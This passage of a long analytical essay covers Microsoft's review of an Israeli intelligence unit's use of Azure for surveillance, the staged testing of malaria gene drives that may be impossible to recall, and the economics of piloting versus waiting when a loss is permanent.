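Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that it had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, which he did not identify. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, went further than Smith and stated that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance.

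| What the journalists reported | What Microsoft has said |
|---|---|
| The Israeli military stored data in the Netherlands | Confirmed that the defence ministry used storage there, but gave no volume |
| The military used Azure's AI services | Confirmed |
| Unit 8200 stored millions of civilians' calls | Not confirmed, because nobody in the review looked at the content |
| Nadella backed the project in 2021 | He attended the meeting for ten minutes, and claims that Microsoft's leaders supported the project are false |
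| Staff in Israel could tell what the data was | The company was never aware of the surveillance |
| Analysts used the calls to plan airstrikes | Not addressed in the published findings of the second review |

The Israeli military's statements are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's findings. It first replied that its agreements with civilian companies are legally supervised and that it fights terrorism in line with international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" (the Israel Defense Forces) on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft confirmed that the defence ministry had been using its storage. The military may have meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data.

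### Why the first review found no misuse

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate material it gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft (2025) responded in May that, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It said it had also hired an outside firm. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) pointed out that Microsoft did not name the firm, publish its report or say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military.

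Microsoft admitted in May that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what Israel did on a government cloud that other companies supply. The data in the Netherlands was on Microsoft's own servers, so neither limit applied to it. Microsoft did not look at that data because it had promised customers not to open their content in this type of investigation. Covington kept to the same promise and worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

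Privacy cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the second review followed the same rule and still found enough to act on. Some of the most telling evidence was in Microsoft's own files. According to the leaked documents, Unit 8200 intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material, and Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The documents apparently did not state the project's purpose, but the unit mainly intercepts communications, so anyone who read them had good reason to ask whose communications were in the data.

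Some employees may have known what the unit was storing. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The Institute for Human Rights and Business wrote in its commentary *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the first review cleared Microsoft "partly because those who knew most told the least". A possible reason is that staff felt torn between the company and the army after the Hamas attack of October 2023. People familiar with the internal investigation said it had examined this possibility, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use*. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Microsoft has not publicly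 accused anyone of withholding information.

If the storage began soon after the engineers started work in early 2022, the detection lag was close to three and a half years. Microsoft then took 50 days from the Guardian's report to disable the services. If staff in Israel understood the project from the start, most of the detection lag arose because they did not tell headquarters, and better technical monitoring would not have shortened it much.

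### Customer privacy and the detection of misuse

Smith told employees that two principles had guided the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it protects its customers' privacy. The principles conflict here because the surest way to learn whether a customer is storing civilians' calls is to open the customer's files.

There are strong reasons to leave the files closed. Hospitals, banks and newspapers also rent cloud storage, and a company that opened a customer's files whenever someone made an accusation would have great power over all of them. Governments would press the company to use that power for them, and a human rights group with powerful enemies could be among the first customers harmed.

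But a supplier that never looks at how customers use its service will struggle to enforce a ban on surveillance. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". Detection therefore depended on insiders willing to leak secrets to reporters. Most customers who break the terms will never attract that much attention. AI developers whose models run on classified networks have a similar problem, and leaks from those networks are presumably less likely.

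Business records can narrow the gap by showing who the customer is, how much it stores, how fast the total is growing and which services it buys. Suppose Microsoft had noticed an intelligence agency storing 8,000 terabytes and buying transcription and translation. At the reporters' conversion rate, that is about 139 million hours of audio. If the agency were recording only 50,000 suspects, it would have about 2,780 hours for each of them, or 116 days of continuous talk. Yet it typically kept recordings for only about a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*. Either much of the data was not phone calls or the agency was recording far more people than it suspected. Microsoft could have asked the agency which was true, since the records alone could not show it.

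Microsoft did something similar in September. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This puts the burden of proof on the customer without anyone at Microsoft opening a file. But a customer with a legitimate secret may have to choose between revealing it and losing the service, and an intelligence agency could lie. Asking for this proof would still have been reasonable in 2022, when the unit had fewer recordings to lose and Microsoft had less revenue at stake.

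Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, raised a different concern when Microsoft set out its terms in May. She compared the company to a tank manufacturer telling a country at war how it may use its tanks. The comparison is apt on the question of democratic authority, but a tank maker's role largely ends at delivery. Microsoft was running the servers every day, which gave it more responsibility for how they were used and more power to stop misuse.

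### What disabling the services changed

The August article gave Unit 8200 warning before Microsoft cut off its access. The Guardian reported that the unit then hurriedly moved the data out of the Netherlands, and the newspaper's sources thought it might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military commented to the Guardian. Fabian reports in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* that military officials said the unit had backed up its data before the cutoff and lost nothing. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision did not damage the military's operational capabilities. These officials had an obvious interest in playing down the loss, and no outside party has verified the transfer. But Microsoft later wrote that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competitor.

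Microsoft could have suspended the services on 15 August, when it announced the second review. At that point it had little more than a newspaper's account, and cutting off a military during a war on that basis would have been a serious step. Suspension might not have helped either, since the unit may already have had copies of the data. A warning period helps customers who depend on a product being withdrawn, but it also gives them time to move disputed data elsewhere.

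The decision stopped Microsoft from supplying the services it had identified, but it may not have kept the surveillance off Azure. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent the military from moving the work to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The unit would probably have had to pay for the move and might have lost some capacity for a while, though one source had said that buying its own servers would have been cheaper than using Microsoft's.

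Microsoft could not undo earlier uses of the recordings, such as any airstrikes or arrests that relied on them. Like the Americans whose records the NSA searched, Palestinians could not report the unit's errors.

Employees had been protesting for more than a year. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the group No Azure for Apartheid, lost his job at Microsoft in October 2024 after helping organise an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. He called the September 2025 decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but objected that Microsoft had disabled only a few services for one unit and kept most of its contract with the military. Microsoft agrees that the wider relationship continues, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel was unaffected. In October, Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) published a letter from several rights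 groups asking the company to suspend any other business that contributed to grave abuses.

### What followed in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company in May 2026. The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that his departure followed an investigation of the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, and that Microsoft put the subsidiary under the management of Microsoft France. ArcaMax reported that neither Haimovich nor Microsoft gave the investigation as the reason for his departure. IHRB's commentary links the changes partly to the servers' location in Europe, which exposed Microsoft to European Union law. Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

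Microsoft published its final account in June, with the same factual findings as in September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised the company for never examining the data and for leaving out the departures in Israel. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its rules apply as circumstances change, clearer guidance for staff, and closer oversight of employees' security clearances outside the United States. The oversight of clearances may matter a good deal, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may learn things they cannot legally tell a manager in Washington state.

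Microsoft had also opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. This is the most promising change if staff in Israel did know what the unit was storing, but it depends on someone wanting to report the misuse. An employee who believes that the recordings prevent attacks on their family will probably not use the channel. The company plans to give updates in its annual human rights report, but it did not promise to publish how many concerns employees raise or how many customers it restricts as a result.

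Some shareholders want an assessment of whether such checks work. Their proposal failed in December 2025 with just over 26% of the vote, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), and a second vote is due on 8 December 2026. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that protesters were still demanding in August 2026 that Microsoft cut all ties with the Israeli military.

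Israel's defence ministry was likely to seek renewal of its main Microsoft contracts later in 2026, probably on a smaller scale, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*. A renewal would let Microsoft ask what the ministry intends to store and about whom before the data arrives.

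## Gene drives and staged testing of a release that may be impossible to recall

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Nobody has a proven way to remove a gene drive once wild mosquitoes are passing it on. The developers recognised that even a small trial might spread, and by August 2026 they had tested gene drives only in containment.

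### How a gene drive spreads

An animal carries two copies of most genes and passes one of them, at random, to each of its offspring, so a gene present in only one copy reaches about half the offspring. Most current gene drives change these odds with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the drive cuts the matching chromosome at the place where the drive is missing. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, so both chromosomes then carry the drive.

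Copying sometimes fails. If it succeeds in a share P of cases, a parent with one copy of the drive passes it to (1 + P)/2 of its offspring. With P = 0.9, that is 95% instead of the usual 50%. Suppose the drive starts as 1% of the gene copies in a population, doesn't harm its carriers, and leaves the gene unchanged when copying fails. Its share rises to 1.9% after one generation, 22% after five and 80% after eight. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 1%.

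A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. A rare drive tends to spread when f × (1 + P) is greater than 1, where f is a carrier's breeding success relative to a wild animal's. With P = 0.9, carriers can have 47% fewer offspring and the drive will still increase. This lets developers design drives that shrink a mosquito population, usually by making females with two copies sterile. Other drives add a gene that stops mosquitoes transmitting the malaria parasite, without reducing their number.

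### What happened in the cages

The best-known experiment, at Imperial College London in 2018, used a drive that disrupts a gene female mosquitoes need to develop normally. The researchers put 600 malaria mosquitoes in each of two cages, and a quarter were males with one copy of the drive. Every mosquito carried the drive after 7 generations in one cage and 11 in the other, and both populations then died out. Researchers later repeated the test in much larger cages at a laboratory in Terni, Italy, which is pictured in Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* Generations overlapped in these cages, as they do in nature, and the drive eliminated the populations within a year.

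An earlier drive had failed in cages because mutations arose that blocked its cut, and these spread and displaced it. The researchers could see this happen, discard the insects and target a gene that tolerates fewer mutations. These were ideal conditions for trial and error because every insect was confined. But the cages had no predators, rainy seasons or competing species, and the mosquitoes in them had far less genetic variety than those across a continent.

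In Tanzania, the Transmission Zero project has tested a malaria-blocking gene against parasites circulating locally. Duncan reports in *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa* that the project's mosquitoes were the first genetically modified ones made in Africa. They can drive the gene through a population only if researchers add the cutting enzyme separately, which is a sensible precaution because escaped mosquitoes could easily mate with wild ones there.

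### What each stage has to show

The main plan for getting from cage to field comes from the World Health Organization (WHO). The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, adapted it in *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), and WHO revised its own version in *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021). The two versions differ in detail but follow the same order:

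| Phase | Where testing happens | What researchers should show before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation (National Academies only) | On paper | Agreed thresholds for success, a containment plan and criteria for choosing sites |
| 1. Laboratory | Small and larger indoor cages | The drive works and stays stable over generations, its effects on other species look acceptable, and methods exist to limit harm from an escape |
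| 2. Confined field tests | Outdoor enclosures, islands or other isolated places | The insects behave as expected in natural conditions, and the mosquito population shrinks or transmits less malaria |
| 3. Staged open releases | A series of larger areas | Fewer people get malaria, and the wider ecosystem shows no unacceptable harm |
| 4. Surveillance | Wherever the drive spreads | No further gate, but monitors check that the benefit lasts and look for new harm |

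The National Academies also want regulators and local communities involved in deciding whether to move to the next stage of testing. They want monitoring in place before release, because a drive may spread faster than anyone can set up monitoring afterwards.

To show what a threshold might look like, the National Academies offer a hypothetical list. The drive should reach more than 95% of the target species, cut its numbers by more than 60% within a year, and show less than 1% interbreeding with related local species over ten generations. The last figure sounds strict but may be far too loose. In a related population of 100,000, 1% would be 1,000 hybrids, and a drive that worked in that species might need only a few dozen to take hold. (For malaria this might be welcome, since some close relatives of the target mosquito also carry the disease.)

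### How few animals could start an invasion

The confined field test is the weak point of this plan, as some of the field's founders pointed out. Kevin Esvelt and George Church helped propose CRISPR gene drives in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014). They and other researchers later modelled an accidental release in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018).

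Other scientists had suggested that resistance might contain an escaped drive. When copying fails, the cell often repairs the cut with a small mutation that makes the gene copy resistant to further cutting. Noble and colleagues modelled this resistance and gave carriers a 10% breeding disadvantage. They assumed that copying succeeded only half the time, although reported rates ran from 37% to 99%. In a population of 500, releasing ten animals with two copies each nearly guaranteed an invasion, and the drive peaked at about 35% of gene copies on average. To keep the average peak below 10%, more than half of the gene copies had to be resistant before the release.

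The model then included five linked populations of 100 animals, with 15 carriers released into one of them. If just one animal moved between populations every two generations, the drive was almost certain to reach another population.

Resistance usually displaced the drive eventually, but this did not restore the original population, because the resistant genes were mutations that the drive had created. Together, the drive and these mutations permanently altered most of the population.

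The model is simple, and real mosquitoes might do worse than the animals in it. Laboratory strains can be poor at attracting wild mates. Mosquitoes also have large families, which makes a small release more likely to die out by chance, so the equivalent of ten animals would be a few dozen mosquitoes. The results apply to drives that alter a population, whereas a drive that shrinks one might wipe out its hosts, and itself, before reaching the next population. Still, a few dozen mosquitoes is a very small number for a field trial, and an island with a harbour probably receives more than one stray mosquito every two generations.

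A confined test of such a drive may therefore become the full release, which greatly reduces the test's value as a pilot. According to Connolly and colleagues, WHO conceded in its 2021 guidance that no clear line separates the confined phase from later ones for this kind of drive, and suggested thinking of "a spectrum of expanding releases". Safety then depends mostly on the decision to move from the laboratory to the field, because that is the last point at which researchers can be confident of stopping.

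### Esvelt on conservation

The 2014 proposal suggested using gene drives to control invasive species, a suggestion Esvelt came to regard as a mistake. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, discussed New Zealand, which had announced a plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050 and was reportedly considering gene drives. New Zealand's possums came from Australia, where they are native. A self-spreading drive that eliminated possums in New Zealand could also eliminate them in Australia if a few carriers reached it.

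Conservationists want to remove a species from one place and keep it elsewhere, which a self-spreading drive cannot reliably do. With malaria, public health officials want to affect the target mosquito everywhere it lives, so spread beyond the trial site is partly the purpose. Noble and colleagues likewise concluded that self-spreading drives suit malaria prevention best. But a drive with an undiscovered fault would spread just as well. Esvelt changed his mind through argument and modelling before anyone had released a drive, so people can sometimes learn about irreversible errors without making them.

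### Substitutes for recall

Developers have proposed several ways to limit a release or partly undo it.

A developer can split a drive so that the part that spreads depends on a second part, which passes to only half of offspring, as ordinary genes do. If the second part causes its carriers to have fewer offspring, it becomes rarer each generation until the drive stops spreading. The mosquito population may then recover as wild mosquitoes move in, but this would not undo harm done in the meantime, such as people catching a disease or a rare predator starving.

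Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, studied drives that spread only above a certain frequency, which can keep them local. If the threshold is 30%, a few migrants carrying the drive into the next valley would fall far below it, and the drive would die out there. Recalling the drive from a place where 900 of 1,000 mosquitoes carry it would require adding more than 2,000 unmodified mosquitoes to push the share below 30%. This comes closest to a real rollback, at least for the genes. But developers would have to release many insects in every district, losing the attraction of a self-spreading drive, which could reach remote villages cheaply.

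Researchers can first release modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, so that the new gene spreads no better than any other. They can learn how well the insects survive, how far they fly and whether villagers accept the work, and a gene that harms its carriers will gradually disappear. They cannot learn how a drive spreads or how soon resistance appears. Transmission Zero could test its malaria-blocking gene this way before adding the drive, but the combination would still be new. OpenAI's April 2025 changes to ChatGPT had also each looked beneficial before they were combined.

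Testing a gene drive on an island slows its spread and makes monitoring easier, but isolation doesn't help recall a drive that has already escaped. Connolly and colleagues point out that mosquitoes travel on ships, aircraft and high-altitude winds, and that WHO does not regard any island as fully secure. Islands in Lake Victoria resemble the mainland more closely, so a trial there would be more informative but probably less isolated.

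A second drive, called a reversal drive, could overwrite the first and restore a working version of the original gene. The National Academies noted in 2016 that researchers had demonstrated this only in the laboratory, and in 2024 Connolly and colleagues still listed ways to reverse a released drive as theoretical. The second drive would leave the cutting enzyme and its guide in the mosquitoes, and it would have to catch up with the first across the same territory. It would also be another self-spreading release and could have its own faults. If the first drive had wiped out a species, no genes would be left to correct. Keepers could reintroduce animals from a captive population, and the National Academies cite cases in which reintroduction reversed wider ecological damage, but this takes time.

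None of these methods restores everything, and a method that limits spread also limits how many people a successful drive would protect.

### The cost of delay

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO estimates cited by Think Global Health. Africa had 95% of the burden, and about three quarters of those who died there were children under five. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, and the parasites to drugs. Between 2023 and 2024, cases rose by 2.9 million in Ethiopia and 1.9 million in Madagascar.

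Because of these deaths, delaying a gene drive can do harm that delaying a chatbot does not. Suppose a drive has a 30% chance of working and, if it works, would prevent a fifth of malaria deaths. Each year of delay would then result in 0.3 × 0.2 × 610,000 = 36,600 additional deaths on average. WHO says decisions should weigh the harm of leaving things as they are as well as the risks of a new method. Rosen goes further in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, arguing that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and people need only be brave enough to use it.

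Connolly and colleagues add that regulators have often approved organisms nobody could recall. Between 1981 and 1995, scientists released a South American wasp 125 times across 22 African countries, and it controlled an insect that was destroying cassava. Regulators relied on careful risk assessment beforehand, not on isolation or a way to reverse the release. This is a good argument against rejecting a release just because it is irreversible. But the group consists largely of people developing gene drives, and its examples are mostly successes. By contrast, Australia is still trying to control the cane toads it imported in 1935 to eat beetles.

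The case for speed also depends on whether other measures could save the same people. Scientific American's *Africa Doesn't Need Genetically Modified Mosquitoes* points to Sri Lanka, which eliminated malaria with conventional tools. In Burkina Faso, recorded cases fell without a gene drive from 10.8 million in 2024 to 7.3 million in 2025, according to TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*. Global malaria programmes had $3.9 billion in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion, so donors concerned about the daily death toll could help now by funding them. These points weaken the case for rushing, though Sri Lanka's success doesn't show that nets and drugs will be enough in the worst-affected parts of Africa.

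Releasing a gene drive too soon could delay the work. Noble and colleagues warned that an unauthorised spread could turn the public against gene drives and other interventions that might save millions of lives. If a botched release would set the work back ten years, a two-year wait would add no delay on average if it lowered the chance of a botched release by at least 20 percentage points. Nobody knows the real figures, but malaria deaths are a reason to avoid a failed release as well as a reason to hurry.

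### Burkina Faso's halt in 2025

Target Malaria, a research consortium supported by the Gates Foundation, had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012. It planned to move in stages from modified mosquitoes without a gene drive to mosquitoes with one. According to Target Malaria (2025), the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release of males without a drive in July 2025, and the villages concerned agreed. On 11 August, its researchers released about 16,000 males, modified to father almost only sons, in the village of Souroukoudingan.

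A week later police raided the partner institute in Bobo-Dioulasso and sealed its laboratories. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reports that officers searched staff and their vehicles for mosquitoes. On 22 August the government announced that it had ended all the project's activities. The institute's scientists killed their remaining mosquitoes, and the government sprayed the village with insecticide. A local coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release, according to APA News (2025).

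The government could try to undo this release because the mosquitoes had no gene drive. Any males that survived the spraying would pass on their modification at no more than the ordinary rate. If all 16,000 had carried a self-spreading drive, the spraying would have had to kill nearly all of them and any offspring, since a few dozen survivors might have been enough to keep the drive spreading.

The project had met every formal requirement, including local consent, but still lost the government's support within days, and with it the chance to learn from the safest kind of release. A similar reversal would be far more serious for a future gene drive, because a government that withdrew its consent a year after the release would have no dependable way to recall the drive.

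### Projects and rules in 2026

Target Malaria still works in Uganda with mosquitoes that have no gene drive, and has no release planned there. Equatorial Guinea has partnered with the University of California Malaria Initiative and is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy. The Transmission Zero team still has to complete risk assessments, work with regulators and consult communities before any field trial, according to Swiss TPH's *Scientists Achieve Landmark Breakthrough in the Fight Against Malaria*. Nation, a Kenyan newspaper, gives 2029 as the target for a release in East Africa, which is consistent with Connolly and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that they hoped for first trials within five years.

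National regulators will decide whether those trials happen. WHO's guidance is voluntary, although UN agencies would need WHO's approval before adopting a drive as a malaria tool. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on modified organisms with 173 member states and the European Union, has its own guidance on gene drives. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024), an expert group that met in early 2024 worked on further voluntary material about mosquitoes. The essay in Think Global Health supports field trials but calls for independent African institutions to run them, with rules on when to stop made public from the start. It argues that developers should supply the mosquitoes and safety data but not judge the results.

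Independent judges would still need to find the drive wherever it went, including in countries that never approved it. When a drive makes up 1% of gene copies, about 2% of mosquitoes carry it, and a team has to test about 150 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. That is manageable in one village, but teams covering a region would have to repeat it often, because in the earlier example the drive went from 1% to 80% in eight generations, less than a year for these mosquitoes.

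## How to weigh a pilot against waiting when the loss is permanent

A developer who may be unable to undo a release can go ahead anyway, try the system on a small scale, or wait for better evidence. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving forests and wilderness. Their best-known result favours waiting, but it assumes that decision-makers will learn something by waiting.

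Suppose a system is sound with probability 0.8, in which case full deployment gains 10. Otherwise it has a flaw that causes a permanent loss of 80. Immediate deployment is then worth, on average:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 8 − 16 = −8

Never deploying is worth 0, so a developer with only these two choices should leave the system alone, even though it is probably sound.

### Keeping the option open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers a wild area that can be developed but never restored. People don't yet know how valuable the area is in its natural state, but they will know more later. If they preserve it now, they can still develop it after learning that it is worth little in that state, but once they develop it, they can't use what they learn. A planner who compares average values today, as if nobody would learn more,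 therefore underrates preservation. Economists call the value this comparison leaves out quasi-option value.

Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages waste information and so make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

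In the example, suppose a year of research will show for certain whether the system is sound. The developer can then deploy a sound system and drop a flawed one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus any value lost to the delay.

Waiting can be right even when immediate deployment looks profitable. If rollback cuts the loss from 80 to 20, immediate deployment is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is still worth 8 before accounting for the delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a stricter test, in which an irreversible project must be better than both waiting and doing nothing. If a year's delay reduces the value of waiting by 5, to 3, deployment passes this test and the developer should deploy at once. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as one cost among others and never claimed that it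 rules an action out.

The calculation also depends on whose losses are included. If a flawed system causes losses of 20 for the developer and 60 for strangers, immediate deployment is worth 4 to the developer and −8 to everyone together. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people choose positions that are easier to reverse when they expect more information. This is some reassurance about how people reason, but a company has different incentives if competitors may take the gain while it waits and its errors mostly hurt others.

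### When only use produces the information

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever anyone does. Miller and Lad questioned this in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* (1984), as did the economist A. M. Freeman in the same year. People can learn some things only by acting, such as by drilling in a wilderness to find out how much oil lies under it.

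If nobody learns anything during a year of waiting, the system in the example is still sound with probability 0.8 and deploying it is still worth −8, so the developer has lost a year for nothing. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual argument for holding back can fail in such cases, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem for car makers, who can settle whether their cars are safe enough only by deploying them at large scale, but are too uncertain about safety to justify doing so.

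OpenAI's case for learning by deploying has the same structure. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote in *Quasi-Option Value* that it "surely requires no algebra" to see that the case for some development is stronger if only development yields the information. But they wanted evidence on whether development is the only source, and on how much development is needed.

They doubted that the oil well was typical. Drilling shows how large the benefit is by revealing how much oil there is. But planners are usually less sure of the environmental harm than of the benefit, and they can study the harm without clearing any land, for example by researching whether local plants have medical uses.

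The same distinction applies to most of the errors in AI and missile defence described so far. OpenAI could have tested its ChatGPT update for sycophancy before releasing it, and exercises had exposed the Patriot's danger to friendly aircraft long before 2003. But only deployment could have revealed how many people would come to rely on a chatbot for personal advice. A developer who says that only deployment can reveal a fault is sometimes right, but should have to name the fault and explain why research would miss it.

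### What a pilot is worth

Now suppose the developer runs a pilot that would reveal a flaw with probability *d*, and expands if nobody raises an alarm. A sound system still gains 10. A flawed one causes the loss only if the pilot misses the flaw, so the plan is worth:

8 − 16 × (1 − *d*)

This leaves out any harm the pilot does itself.

| Choice | If a flaw costs 80 | If rollback cuts this to 20 |
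|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | −8 | 4 |
| Pilot with *d* = 0.5, then expand | 0 | 6 |
| Pilot with *d* = 0.9, then expand | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Free research that settles the matter | 8 | 8 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 |

Full deployment breaks even when the chance of a flaw is one in nine, or 11%, because eight gains of 10 then balance one loss of 80. The chance starts at 20%. A quiet pilot lowers it to about 2% if *d* = 0.9, but only to 11%, the break-even point, if *d* = 0.5.

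If *d* is 0.4, expansion after a quiet pilot is worth −1.6, so the developer should not expand, whatever the pilot finds. Graham-Tomasi (1993) makes the general point in *Quasi-Option Value* that the prospect of information matters only if the news could be good or bad, and so might change what people do. A pilot too weak to justify expansion has no value as a test, however many users it includes. But it can do harm if the developer expands anyway and cites the quiet result.

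The formula also applies to research. If a year of laboratory work would reveal a flaw with probability 0.7, waiting for it is worth 8 − 16 × 0.3 = 3.2, minus the loss from delay. The pilot, with *d* = 0.9, is worth 6.4 before subtracting any permanent harm a flawed system might do during it. If that harm is 10, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the pilot is worth 4.4.

It may be better to do the research first and then run the pilot. If the two miss flaws independently, only 3% of flawed systems get past both, and most never reach the pilot. The combined plan is worth 7.52 − 0.6 = 6.92, so doing the research first is worthwhile if the delay reduces that value by less than about 2.5.

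*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) models the choice when people can learn both by testing and by waiting. In the model, the more of a forest people clear, the more likely they are to learn what the rest is worth. When holding back means giving up so much that people would otherwise clear everything, the chance to learn by testing leads them to clear only part of the forest. It leads them to clear more when they would give up little by holding back and would otherwise have waited. Testing is also worth more in the model when information is more likely to arrive from elsewhere.

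Whether a pilot makes permanent loss more or less likely depends on what it replaces. It lowers the risk if a company would otherwise release a chatbot to everyone, but raises it if researchers would otherwise keep their mosquitoes in cages.

The model assumes that a small test destroys only a small part of the forest, which may not be true of a self-spreading gene drive. Suppose a pilot with *d* = 0.9 also has a 45% chance of spreading beyond recall before anyone can act on an alarm. The chance of finding a flaw in time is then 0.9 × 0.55, or just under half, and the plan's expected value is slightly negative. If the spread is certain, the pilot is worth −8, the same as full release, however well the researchers monitor it.

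The rollback figures depend on a similar unstated condition. Rollback cuts the loss to 20 only if someone notices the flaw soon enough to use it. If that happens in half of cases and the loss is 80 in the rest, immediate deployment is worth −2 instead of 4. It breaks even when people notice in time in two cases out of three. A developer with a tested rollback procedure has shown that it can respond once a flaw is noticed, but it also needs evidence that someone will notice in time. The longer the detection and correction lags, the closer the loss stays to 80.

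### What a clean record proves

Developers often cite a run of uses without a known failure as evidence that a system is safe. If a system fails in a share *p* of its uses, and each use is independent, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 3,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A system that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 uses without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but that cannot be established from the record alone.

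The bound assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If people notice only some of them, the developer has to divide by that share:

upper bound = 3 / (*n* × share of failures noticed)

If only one failure in ten is noticed, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 uses with no noticed failures is 3/300, or 1 in 100. The same record would give a bound of 1 in 1,000 if every failure were noticed. At 50,000 uses a day, the higher bound allows up to 500 failures a day instead of 50. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the developer needs either 30,000 clean uses at the same level of attention or a reliable check of all 3,000 that finds no failures.

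The chance *d* that the pilot reveals the flaw depends on how often the flaw causes failures, how many uses the pilot includes, and what share of the failures people notice. Suppose the flaw makes the system fail once in 1,000 uses, and the pilot consists of 3,000 uses. If people notice every failure, the pilot has a 95% chance of revealing the flaw, and the plan is worth 7.2. If they notice one in ten, the chance falls to 26% and the plan is worth about −3.9, so monitoring alone can determine whether the developer should accept the plan.

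Showing that a serious failure is rare can take a very large number of trials. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate, consistent with the 3/*n* rule, that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, who kill about one per 100 million miles. Waymo, a self-driving car company, had covered about 20 million miles at the time, though it has driven far more since. Road deaths are among the easiest errors to notice. If people noticed only one in ten, the cars would have to cover 2.75 billion miles without a noticed death.

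A clean record should not have to be the only evidence that a system is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that established industries also rely on prescribed ways of designing and checking a system, partly because showing very low failure rates through operation alone may take an infeasible amount of operation. Developers can also widen use gradually, which keeps exposure small while there is little evidence and lets each clean period support a limited prediction about the next. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe this approach in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

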